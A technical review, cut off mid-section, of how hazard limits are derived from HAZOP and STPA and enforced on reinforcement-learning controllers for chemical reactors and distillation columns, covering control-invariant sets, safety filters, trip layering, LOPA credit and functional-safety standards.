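# Enforcing process hazard limits on reinforcement-learning controllers for reactors and distillation columns

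## Learned controllers, process hazards and the places where a limit can be enforced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Chemical engineers use it to build controllers, which are programs that set valves, heaters and pumps based on a process's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Most published studies use simulated reactors and distillation columns, though at least one such controller has operated real equipment for years.

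Chemical plants also have limits that no controller should cross, even to increase production. Teams of engineers identify these limits in hazard studies, where they work out how a process could injure people or release its contents. A *hazard constraint* is a limit on a process state or control action that could lead to harm if breached, such as a maximum reactor temperature. Basic reinforcement learning does not enforce such limits. It finds good actions through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known, and some of those actions are dangerous in a reactor.

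### The learning loop

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain the method on a process simple enough to draw as a grid. One axis is temperature, in steps from low to high, and the other is concentration. The cell in which the process sits is its *state*. The controller picks an *action*, such as high coolant flow, and the process moves to a new cell, though not with certainty. In their example, high coolant flow takes the process from medium to low temperature 90% of the time, and in the other 10% a disturbance leaves it where it was. A number called the *reward* then scores the step, higher near the target state and lower for wasted energy. (Control engineers often write the same thing as a cost to minimise.)

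Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy still supplies an action when a disturbance pushes the process off course, whereas a recipe goes wrong because it fixes the sequence of actions in advance. Whether the policy's action is good depends on how much the training covered similar states.

An action can look good now and cause trouble an hour later, so the learning algorithm scores it by everything that follows. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, give the usual sum, the *return*:

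G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return over many runs. This creates a safety problem because a policy can have a high average return even if one run in a thousand ends very badly.

Real processes have continuous temperatures and flows, so a neural network usually replaces the grid. The algorithm runs the current policy, varies its actions a little at random, compares the returns and adjusts the network towards the actions that did better. This can take thousands of runs, far more than anyone would allow on a plant, so engineers do most of the training in a simulator. Once trained, the policy takes little computation to run. Devarakonda and colleagues describe a controller for a batch bioprocess that took three hours to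 train and 0.002 seconds to run online.

Two older kinds of controller dominate industry. A PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative) works from the error e, the gap between a measurement and its target:

u = K_p·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

The output u, such as a valve position, depends on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, and an engineer tunes the three constants. The formula contains no model of the process and no limit on temperature or pressure, whereas model predictive control (MPC) includes both. As *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the controller uses a model at every step to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, subject to explicit limits. It applies only the first action, measures the process again and solves the problem again.

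A learned policy differs from MPC mainly in when the optimisation happens. MPC optimises while the plant runs, with the limits written into the problem, whereas reinforcement learning optimises beforehand and produces a function that does not contain the limits. Bloor and colleagues count explicit constraint handling as a major advantage of MPC and a major difficulty for reinforcement learning. They also describe MPC as having difficulty with strongly nonlinear processes, uncertainty and computing time. Devarakonda and colleagues report a comparison on three simulated processes in which neither method was better overall. MPC with models learned from data needed less data and gave steadier costs, while reinforcement learning coped better with complicated dynamics such as periodic cycling.

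A reinforcement-learning policy controls two valves on a butadiene column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese rubber producer. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the vendor Yokogawa sponsored, operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy then took direct control of the valves, first in a 35-day trial in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and by now for more than four years. ENEOS Materials reports that it uses about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption as a world first.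 It made AI functions standard in its CENTUM plant control system from 19 November 2026, according to its press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

Rule-based limits confined the policy at Yokkaichi throughout, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic trips that act when a measurement passes a set value) stayed active. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The article gives no count of how often the rule-based limits took effect. The four good years are therefore evidence for the policy and these safeguards together, and it is hard to tell how much the policy contributed.

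### Reactors that run away and columns that flood

Many industrial reactions are exothermic: they give off heat. For a simple reaction the heat produced per second is

q_produced = (−ΔH)·V·c·k₀·e^(−E/RT)

where ΔH is the heat of reaction (negative when the reaction gives off heat), V the volume, c the concentration of reactant and T the absolute temperature; k₀, E and R are constants. Temperature sits in the exponent. A cooling jacket takes heat away at the rate

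q_removed = U·A·(T − T_c)

where A is the area of the cooled wall, U measures how well it conducts heat, and T_c is the coolant temperature. Here temperature enters only as a difference. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a rule of thumb: the reaction rate, and the heat with it, roughly doubles for every 10 °C. Above some temperature the exponential curve overtakes the straight line for good. More heat speeds up the reaction, which makes more heat, and the reactor is in *thermal runaway*.

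Cooling system failure is the most common cause of runaway accidents, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws lessons from 90 of them. In its typical case, a batch reactor is at its normal working temperature when the power fails or someone forgets to start the stirrer. The unreacted material keeps reacting and raises the temperature in proportion to its amount. At the peak temperature, a second reaction may begin, in which the contents decompose and release more heat. The danger therefore depends as much on the amount of unreacted material as on the reactor's temperature.

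Charging the wrong amount of an ingredient can also cause a runaway reaction. In one accident in the bulletin, a vessel for making resin received 30 tonnes of dicyclopentadiene, a reactive hydrocarbon, where the recipe called for 20. The reaction ran away and burst the vessel, whose safety valve was too small. Three people died, and heavy parts landed up to a kilometre away.

The bulletin also warns that people who do not understand the chemistry may come to tolerate occasional breaches of temperature and pressure limits because nothing happened the last time. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same mistake if the reward counts only yield and energy. A run that exceeds the temperature limit and comes back down then scores as well as one that stayed well below it, and possibly better.

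Distillation columns are slower than reactors and fail differently. A column separates liquids by boiling point. A heat exchanger at the bottom, the reboiler, boils part of the liquid. The vapour rises through trays or packing while liquid runs down against it, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, part of which returns to the column as *reflux*. If the vapour flows too fast, it keeps the liquid from running down and the column *floods*. Liquid accumulates on the trays, the pressure drop across them rises and the separation collapses. If the condenser loses its cooling while the reboiler keeps boiling, the vapour stops condensing and the pressure rises until a relief valve opens or someone cuts the heat. If the liquid level at the bottom falls too low, the reboiler runs dry, and its hot surfaces can overheat and residue can bake onto them.

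Delays make control harder to learn. Extra reflux passes down the column tray by tray and may take many minutes to reach the bottom, and product compositions can take hours to settle. The learning algorithm therefore has to connect a bad reward with an action many steps earlier. A safety check that covers only the next step will also miss harm that occurs later.

### Within limits and already lost

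A limit on the present state is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reactor has its cooling fully open, with coolant at 70 °C. When the reactor is at 80 °C, the reaction produces 100 units of heat and the jacket removes 100. Heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise, while heat removal grows by 10 units per degree. A steady feed keeps the concentration constant. The hazard study has set a maximum reactor temperature of 100 °C.

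| Reactor temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed at full cooling | Temperature then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 | 100 | holds |
| 85 °C | 141 | 150 | falls |
| 90 °C | 200 | 200 | holds, barely |
| 95 °C | 283 | 250 | rises |
| 100 °C | 400 | 300 | rises faster |

The reactor is at 95 °C, and its temperature is still rising with the cooling at maximum. Nothing the controller can do will keep it below the 100 °C limit, but an alarm set at 100 °C has not yet sounded.

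The *safe set* is the set of all states that currently satisfy the hazard constraints, which in the example means every temperature up to 100 °C. In the definition that Devarakonda and colleagues give, a set is *control-invariant* if, for every state x in it, some allowed action u keeps the next state f(x, u) in the set. A process that starts in such a set can stay there forever if the controller always chooses such an action. In the example, the largest control-invariant set within the limit ends at 90 °C. Between 90 and 100 °C, the process still meets the limit, but no sequence of allowed actions can keep it from eventually exceeding it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines safety itself in this way, calling a process safe if no path that starts among the safe states ever leaves them.

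Two controllers on the same column, with the same limits, can have different control-invariant sets if they are allowed different actions. Suppose the liquid level at the bottom of the column will fall far enough to uncover the reboiler in ten minutes, and extra reflux takes twenty minutes to reach the bottom. This state is outside the set if the controller can change only the reflux, but inside it if the controller can also cut the steam to the reboiler.

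The boundary also depends on a model of the process and can be sensitive to small changes in conditions. If the coolant in the example warms by one degree, to 71 °C, heat production exceeds removal at every temperature, and the control-invariant set disappears even though the limit and the policy have not changed. Devarakonda and colleagues mention a *robust* version of the definition, which requires the process to stay in the set even under disturbances. This set is smaller, and someone has to decide in advance how large the disturbances can be. Both kinds of set are hard to compute for large processes, and Bloor and colleagues point out that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables.

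Some of those variables may have no instrument. In 2012 a storage tank of acrylic acid exploded at Nippon Shokubai's Himeji plant in Japan, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people. The acid in the upper part of the tank had been hot and stagnant, and the European Commission bulletin lists missing thermometers among the reasons nobody noticed until it was polymerising. No controller, learned or not, could have enforced a limit on that temperature without a measurement of it.

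### How strong a guarantee, and in which phase

"The controller respects the limit" can mean several things. Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims in robotics into three levels, and Devarakonda and colleagues adopt these levels for chemical processes.

At the weakest level a method only encourages the controller to stay within the limit, or bounds violations *in expectation*. Give each minute above the maximum temperature a cost of one. The requirement is then

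E[total cost of a run] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and d is a budget that the designer picks. With d = 1, a policy passes if 99 batches stay below the limit and the hundredth spends 100 minutes above it. For energy use such a bound is reasonable. For runaway it is close to worthless, because the hundredth batch is the one that matters.

The middle level is a *chance constraint*, a requirement that the limit hold with at least a stated probability:

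Pr(limit holds) ≥ p

Whether p applies to each step or to a whole run makes a large difference. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step, as do Bloor and colleagues. At one decision every 15 minutes, the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi would have contained 3,360 decisions. A limit that held with a probability of exactly 99.9% at each decision would still be violated about three times on average over the trial. A figure such as "99%" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labelled "per step" or "per batch".

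A *pathwise* constraint, the strongest kind, requires the limit to hold at every moment of every run. A maximum temperature in a hazard study is normally meant as a pathwise constraint. No method guarantees this unconditionally. Brunke and colleagues point out that any safety guarantee depends on the assumptions and structure built into the problem, typically a model of the process and a bound on the disturbances. A proof for the reactor above with coolant at 70 °C would be correct but would guarantee nothing on a day when the coolant came in at 71 °C.

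The second question is when the guarantee applies. Bloor and colleagues distinguish training, when the controller explores, from use, when the finished policy runs the process. They also distinguish statistical safety, which holds in expectation, from hard safety, which holds at every time step, and they treat chance constraints separately. They conclude that process engineering applications typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas the standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety for the finished policy.

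The danger of violating limits during training depends on where the training happens. An explosion in a simulated reactor wastes only computing time. But a policy that never crossed a limit in the simulator may cross it on the plant because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, such as an aged catalyst, a new feedstock or warmer cooling water. Some engineers reduce the mismatch by continuing to train on the real process. In the bioprocess project that Devarakonda and colleagues describe, the designers froze part of the network after the simulator stage and retrained the last layers on live data. Exploration then takes place in a real vessel, where violations during training can cause physical harm.

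### Where a limit can act

The simplest way to impose a limit is to restrict the range of actions. If a valve must never open beyond 60%, the designer gives the policy only actions up to 60%. Devarakonda and colleagues note that limits on inputs are fairly easy to build in this way, but limits on states are not, because a state such as temperature depends on the process's response as well as the controller's actions.

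Designers can also put the limit into the reward. A *reward penalty* subtracts a chosen amount whenever the process crosses the limit, so training favours policies that stay clear of it.

A third option, *constrained reinforcement learning*, leaves the reward unchanged and has the algorithm maximise it subject to a separate bound on the cost or probability of violations. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Designers may also tighten the limit by a margin, called a *backoff*, so that the process stays within the true limit despite uncertainty.

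Certificate functions come from control theory. A *Lyapunov function* only decreases as the process moves, like the energy of a ball settling into a bowl, and this certifies stability. A *control barrier function* limits how fast the process may approach the edge of a chosen set of states, which keeps it from crossing that edge.

Finally, a *safety filter* can sit between the policy and the plant, checking each proposed action and changing any that would risk breaking a limit. A *shield* is a safety filter that uses rules computed from a formal specification and a model. Some filters hand control to a trusted *backup controller* when they reject an action. The handover must happen while the process is still inside the control-invariant set. In the example reactor at 95 °C, the cooling is already fully open, so the backup controller could not increase it and the temperature would keep rising.

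## From a hazard study to a limit that software can check

Penalties, barrier functions and filters all need the limit as a formula, but hazard teams write in words. Someone has to turn "loss of cooling, possible runaway" into a condition that a program can evaluate every few seconds, and that condition can miss part of the hazard.

A *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) is a team review of how each process variable could deviate, and with what causes and consequences. *STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) instead identifies control actions that are unsafe in a given context. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), it assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. It therefore suits a learned policy, which can cause an accident even when its software runs as designed.

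### A reactor with two valves

John Thomas, who teaches STPA at MIT, uses a small chemical reactor as a class exercise. In the version in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, a toxic catalyst flows into the vessel through one valve, and the reaction produces heat and pressure. Water flows through a second valve and, with a condenser, cools the reactor. A computer opens and closes both valves. An operator supervises the computer and can start or stop the process.

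The analysis begins with the *losses*, the unacceptable outcomes, which here are deaths from exposure to the chemical and financial loss to the company. Next come the *hazards*, states of the plant that can lead to a loss, mainly a release of the toxic chemical. The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of what controls what and what feedback each controller receives.

Using the diagram, the analyst asks how each command could cause the hazard. The controller might fail to give the command, give it when it should not, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Any of these that could cause the hazard is an *unsafe control action*. Thomas describes each one by the controller, the command, whether the controller gave it, and the context. The context matters most, because closing the water valve is routine at the end of a run but dangerous while catalyst is flowing.

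| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open | Must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open |
| Given wrongly | Closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open | Must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
| Too late | Closes the catalyst valve more than X seconds after the water valve closes | Must close the catalyst valve within X seconds of the water valve closing |
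| Stopped too soon | Stops closing the catalyst valve too soon when the water valve is closed | Must keep closing the catalyst valve until it is fully shut |

Thomas states the two constraints on the water valve. The constraint with the deadline follows a template from *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) that requires a controller to give a command within a stated number of seconds of an event. The constraint about finishing the closure simply inverts the unsafe action.

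The step from these sentences to formulas is short for the water valve. Write c = 1 when the catalyst valve is open and w = 1 when the water valve is open. The first constraint becomes

c = 1 ⇒ w = 1

which restricts states. The second restricts actions: when c = 1, the command "close water" is not available. But a reinforcement-learning policy usually sets a valve anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the engineer must then decide how much water counts as "open":

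F_water ≥ F_min whenever F_catalyst > 0

F_min is the flow that removes all the heat the reaction can produce at the highest permitted catalyst flow. STPA does not supply this value, so engineers have to calculate it from the heat balance, which requires laboratory data or a model.

### Rules that need a clock

Suppose the allowed delay X is 30 seconds and the water valve closes because its air supply fails. The temperatures below are invented, with a maximum of 100 °C.

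| Time since the water stopped | Catalyst valve | Temperature | Temperature limit | 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | open | 80 °C | met | met |
| 20 s | open | 81 °C | met | met |
| 40 s | open | 83 °C | met | broken |
| 60 s | shut | 86 °C | met | already broken |
| 10 min | shut | 104 °C | broken | already broken |

A program that checks only the temperature detects the problem too late. The catalyst that entered during the extra half-minute is still reacting in the vessel, and no valve can remove it. A lower temperature limit, say 82 °C, would have caught this run, but not one that started at 70 °C.

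At 20 and at 40 seconds the valves are in the same positions, yet one situation is acceptable and the other is not. No formula that looks only at the present valve positions can tell them apart. *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can:

□( c ∧ ¬w → ◇≤30 s (¬c ∨ w) )

The box means "always" and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 30 seconds". Whenever the catalyst valve is open and the water valve is shut, either the catalyst valve must shut or the water valve must reopen within 30 seconds.

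A timer, τ, does the same job. It counts the seconds the catalyst valve has been open without water and resets to zero when that condition ends. The rule is now τ ≤ 30, an ordinary limit on a state that includes one extra number. Software that builds shields from temporal-logic formulas adds this kind of memory automatically. The policy also needs τ as an input. Without it, the policy can receive identical inputs at two moments that require different actions, and training cannot teach it to distinguish them.

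Checking for "stopped too soon" also requires the program to remember when a valve closure is in progress. Once the computer starts to close the catalyst valve, it must hold the command until a position switch confirms that the valve is shut. A valve that stops at 5% open still lets some toxic catalyst through, and the temperature may barely change. Similarly, the cooling water must keep running for a set time after the catalyst valve shuts, because unreacted material continues to produce heat. If the plant could measure that material directly, a limit on its amount could replace the timer.

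### The same reactor in a HAZOP

HAZOP teams start from the equipment. As Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, describe the procedure, the team divides the piping diagram into sections called nodes and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to the temperature, pressure and flow in each. For Thomas's reactor, one row might read:

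| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water line |
| Deviation | No flow |
| Causes | Water valve shut, pump stopped, line blocked |
| Consequences | Temperature and pressure rise; runaway; release of toxic contents |
| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm and trip |
| Recommended action | Shut the catalyst valve automatically on low water flow |

This row leads directly to limits on measurements, namely a maximum temperature and a minimum water flow. It also covers causes unrelated to the computer, such as a blocked line. It does not cover how quickly the catalyst valve must shut, or whether the computer might give its commands in the wrong order. Teams that study batch processes add guide words such as "early" and "late", which fills some of these gaps. Marques and Alvarez note other gaps in conventional HAZOP, including interactions between several variables and the size and duration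 of a failure.

Their own study goes all the way from a HAZOP table to a formula inside a controller, though the controller is MPC. The process is a simulated 3,000-litre reactor that makes polystyrene. They simulated hotter feed, more initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction) and warmer coolant, and found that each could raise the reactor temperature towards runaway. The HAZOP table's recommendation is a "safety index" with a ceiling:

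S = 200·(T/323.5)² + 100·(T_c/305.2)² + 25·(η/3.89)² ≤ 320

T and T_c are the reactor and coolant temperatures in kelvin, η is the viscosity of the polymer, and the divisors are the normal steady-state values. Marques and Alvarez chose the weights and the ceiling empirically.

At the normal steady state, every ratio in the formula is 1 and S is 325, which already exceeds the ceiling, so the optimiser has to move the reactor to a different operating point. A more serious problem is that S falls with viscosity, and the paper's HAZOP table lists falling viscosity as a consequence of the same deviations that heat the reactor. A drop in η from 3.89 to 3.5 cancels the effect on S of a temperature rise of almost 4 K, a weakness that a ceiling on T alone would not have.

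In the simulations, feed that arrived 4 K too hot took the reactor to about 331.5 K without the controller and 321 K with it. Coolant that arrived 6 K too warm took it to about 331 K without the controller and 323.5 K with it. Because these runs compare a controlled reactor with an uncontrolled one, they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the safety index and how much from ordinary MPC. The index is also part of a slow economic layer that sets the MPC's targets perhaps once an hour. It therefore limits where the reactor settles, but a fast excursion could begin and end between two of its calculations.

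### Two ways of joining STPA to reinforcement learning

*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to do part of the hazard analysis. Human analysts carry out the first three stages of STPA, up to the unsafe control actions, and their results define the learning problem. The states come from the controller's model of the process, the actions are the controller's commands, and the reward is positive for safe actions and negative for unsafe ones. After training, the program runs the policy many times and records every path that ends in a hazard. The last safe steps before the hazard form a *loss scenario*, an account of how the unsafe action arose, which analysts would otherwise have to work out by hand.

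Chang and colleagues tested the method on platform screen doors, the doors between a railway platform and the train. The state consists of the door position (four values), the train's motion (three) and whether an obstacle is present (two). With two commands, open and close, there are 48 combinations of state and command, half of them hazardous. The program trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran for another 1,000, from which they derived 38 loss scenarios. Most of the hazardous combinations involved closing the door on a person or object, but the most frequent hazard in the runs was a door that stayed open as the train prepared to leave, at 38% of the total. This difference is useful to a designer because a count of dangerous states doesn't show how often the system reaches them.

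However, the frequencies describe only this policy in this simulator, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the STPA or the control algorithm carry over into the environment. The state also doesn't include time, so a late command can appear only as a wrong command in the present state. The same simplification failed for the catalyst valve. The approach is also easier to apply to doors, which have 48 combinations of state values, than to a reactor, whose temperatures and flows vary continuously.

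Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, apply the hazard analysis to an existing policy. They divide the task into phases, because nobody can isolate individual control decisions inside a neural network. For each phase they list the unsafe actions, then run the policy under disturbances such as sensor noise, slow actuators and wind, and examine the paths that fail. They use the findings to train the policy further, with *reward shaping*, which adds penalties for the unsafe behaviour, and a *curriculum*, which introduces the difficult conditions gradually. They repeat the cycle until the policy meets the safety criteria.

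Their test case is a simulated delivery drone in a forest, which must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. It trained for 20 million steps. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, its success rate fell steeply with the wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With no wind, the drone completed 90% of deliveries around a cluster of three trees and all 20 around a single tree. Even with the single tree, it came within 0.25 m of the tree, which counting only successful deliveries would not have shown.

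Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the policy is safe to use near its training conditions and in winds up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is generous, because a 95% success rate means one failure in 20, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%. As remedies, they add training stages at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but they do not report how the retrained policy performed. They state that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. They also reinterpret "stopped too soon" as avoidance "with insufficient magnitude", so their analysis, too, leaves out duration.

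Both methods put the hazards in the reward. A penalty lowers the reward for an unsafe action, but a policy may still take that action if the expected gain is larger than the penalty. A runtime monitor could instead enforce the wind bound from the drone study, but neither study builds such a monitor or turns an unsafe control action into a rule that the policy cannot break.

No published study appears to derive a formula from a HAZOP or STPA of a chemical process and then enforce it on a reinforcement-learning controller. The polystyrene study has the hazard table and the formula but uses MPC. Reinforcement-learning studies generally start with a given limit, such as a maximum temperature, and the reader cannot tell which hazards it covers or whether a timing rule was also needed.

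### How far below the danger the limit belongs

A plant has several limits on the same temperature, one above the other. The example reactor from the introduction, with its maximum of 100 °C, shows how engineers might space them. The numbers are again invented.

The highest is the design limit, which the vessel and its contents must not pass. Below it is the *trip*, the temperature at which the safety system acts by itself. Here the trip shuts off the feed. It has to come early enough for the temperature to peak below the design limit:

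T_trip = T_design − r·t − e − ΔT

In the worst case the team considers, the temperature rises at 2 °C per minute, and the sensor and valve together take 1 minute to respond. The measurement may be wrong by 1 °C, and material already in the vessel adds another 5 °C after the feed stops. For a limit of 100 °C, the trip temperature is therefore 100 − 2 − 1 − 5 = 92 °C.

| Level | Temperature | Purpose |
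|---|---|---|
| Design limit | 100 °C | Hazard-study maximum |
| Trip | 92 °C | Safety system stops the feed |
| Alarm | 87 °C | Operator has 10 minutes if the temperature drifts up at 0.5 °C per minute |
| Operating limit | 84 °C | Policy or filter must keep the measured temperature below this |
| Target | 80 °C | Normal operation |

The software should enforce the operating limit, which is set 3 °C below the alarm to allow 1 °C for measurement error and 2 °C for a fast rise between checks one minute apart. This limit is well inside the control-invariant set, which ends at 90 °C. The trip can be set outside that set, at 92 °C, only because it stops the feed, which the policy's cooling valve cannot do. This spacing assumes that the coolant is at 70 °C. At 71 °C there is no control-invariant set, and the trip is the only protection left.

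If a designer trains the policy against the 100 °C design limit instead of the operating limit, the most profitable policy may run at 95 °C and trip the plant every time. The choice of limit also affects published results, because a policy that often reaches 88 °C has many violations of the operating limit and none of the design limit.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a reactor and distillation column with such layers to test language models as plant operators. The operator may request reactor temperatures between 325 and 340 K. At 348 K a trip cuts the heating and starts emergency cooling, and nobody can reset it until the temperature falls below 345 K. The 8 K gap is necessary because, as Vyas and Mercangöz warn, the temperature may leave safe limits on its way to a permitted target. They chose the trip points for the benchmark and did not derive them from a HAZOP.

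### Why the filter cannot replace the trip

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, treats the control system and the *safety instrumented system* as separate. The control system runs the plant from minute to minute. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and acts only when a measurement reaches a trip point. Separation is also the preferred design in IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016). But IEC 61508 allows safety functions inside the control system, under rules that keep the failure of a less critical function from disabling a more critical one.

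Vyas and Mercangöz simulate a fault that shows the value of separating the safety system from the controller. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and a pressure sensor begins to read 1.2 bar too low. The controller responds by closing the hydrogen vent to raise the pressure. By the time the sensor reads 3.0 bar again, the true pressure would be 4.2 bar. A filter that used the same sensor would allow every one of these moves, even if its mathematics were sound. The simulated safety system reads the true pressure, and at 4.0 bar it cuts the heating and opens the vents. A real one would need a second sensor, which would have its own errors. Separate logic does not help if the valve itself has failed. In another simulated fault, the vent opens to only 20%, whatever the safety system commands.

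How much a filter is worth in a formal safety case depends on *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), the usual method for deciding how much protection a plant needs. The team estimates how often something starts an accident and multiplies by the probability that each protection layer fails:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

If f exceeds the tolerable frequency, the team typically adds a safety function reliable enough to reduce f to that frequency (*Cyber LOPA*, 2020). The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* notes that a cyberattack can defeat the control and safety systems together. The failure of a sensor that both systems share can do the same.

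Suppose a learned policy would drive the reactor towards runaway once in ten years, and the company tolerates one runaway in 100,000 years. The protection layers must then reduce the frequency by a factor of 10,000. A relief valve that fails once in 100 demands provides a factor of 100, so the safety instrumented system must provide the remaining factor of 100. IEC 61511 limits the credit for a protective function in the ordinary control system to a factor of 10. If the filter received that full credit, the safety instrumented system would need to provide a factor of only 10.

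The filter gets that credit only if the fault that makes the policy fail does not also disable the filter. A cautious team would give no credit to a filter that runs on the same computer and reads the same thermometer as the policy. A separate computer and sensor could justify the full factor of 10. To claim more, engineers would have to build and maintain the filter to safety-system standards, which would make it part of the safety system. A mathematical proof does not raise the cap, because it covers the algorithm but not the wiring, the calibration or the changes engineers make to the settings.

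Evidence about the policy is just as hard to get. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, IEC 61508 allows the control system at most one dangerous failure a year if the protection system is to face at most one demand a year. Testing alone would take about three years of operation without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy meets this rate.

Even without formal credit, a good filter can reduce how often the safety system has to act. In the benchmark of Vyas and Mercangöz, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened. When a check screened the agents' proposed actions, three of the four language models reduced this to between 5 and 8. With the smallest model, there were 13 stops without a check, 7 when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when another language model did, so a poor filter can be worse than none. In four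 scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action available to the agents would have prevented the stop. The simulator also paused the process while the agents decided, whereas a real plant would keep running.

### Standards for AI near safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), states that existing functional-safety standards contain little about learned software and that some forbid it in safety functions. The technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, the arrangement at Yokkaichi, and has a clause on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

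The final draft from ISO/IEC (2023) classifies applications by how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. At level A1, AI makes automated decisions inside the safety system. At level C, it is outside the safety system but can affect the safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. A reinforcement-learning controller that moves reactor valves fits level C, since a bad policy trips the safety system more often. A filter with fixed rules is ordinary software and falls under the ordinary standards. If the filter uses a learned model of the process and the plant depends on the filter for safety, the AI is inside the safety function and level A1 applies.

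Level D is easier to reach for software that only advises. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. Its designers claim level D because a separate emergency shutdown system that uses conventional logic performs the safety function.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes bringing AI under the existing rules by treating its errors as random failures and giving them a share of the failure budget that engineers already allow for hardware. But a fixed neural network makes the same mistake every time the plant is in the same state, so its failure rate depends on how often the plant enters the states that the network handles wrongly. That frequency can change with a new feedstock or a hot summer.

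A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing international standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. The project page for part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, again includes conventional safety functions around AI systems in the scope. Part 3 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 the hydrogen study still described the specification as under development, so a plant that installs a learned controller today has guidance to follow but no finished AI safety standard to certify it against.

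## A batch polymerisation reactor: penalties in the reward and a restricted choice of actions

Once a hazard constraint is written as a formula, the simplest way to include it in the learning is to penalise violations in the reward. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, observe that engineers mostly handle constraints this way in practice, although dedicated methods exist. Their study, on a simulated industrial reactor, combines penalties with a restriction on the actions. The policy chooses only the settings of an operating recipe, and PID controllers handle the minute-by-minute control.

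### A limit on what a cooling failure would do

The reactor makes polymer in batches. A feed stream adds water and monomer, the small molecules that link up into polymer, and the reaction gives off a lot of heat. A jacket and an external heat exchanger can each heat or cool the contents. The controller sets the feed rate and the temperatures of the water entering the jacket and the heat exchanger.

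The model is an example in do-mpc, an open-source toolbox for model predictive control. do-mpc's *Industrial polymerization reactor* lists these limits, among others:

| Quantity | Limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 88 to 92 °C | State, for product quality |
| Adiabatic temperature | at most 109 °C | State, for safety |
| Accumulated feed | at most 30,000 kg | State |
| Feed rate | 0 to 30,000 kg/h | Action |
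| Water temperature at both inlets | 60 to 100 °C | Action |

The *adiabatic temperature* is the temperature the contents would reach if all cooling failed and the remaining monomer reacted:

T_ad = T_R + (ΔH/c_p)·(m_M/m_total)

T_R is the reactor temperature, m_M the mass of unreacted monomer and m_total the mass of the contents. ΔH is the heat released per kilogram of monomer, 950 kJ, and c_p is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of contents by one degree, 5 kJ. A reactor at 90 °C has 19 degrees to spare, so monomer may make up at most 19 × 5/950 = 10% of the contents. This limit restricts the unreacted material directly, and the reactor with the catalyst valve had no limit of this kind.

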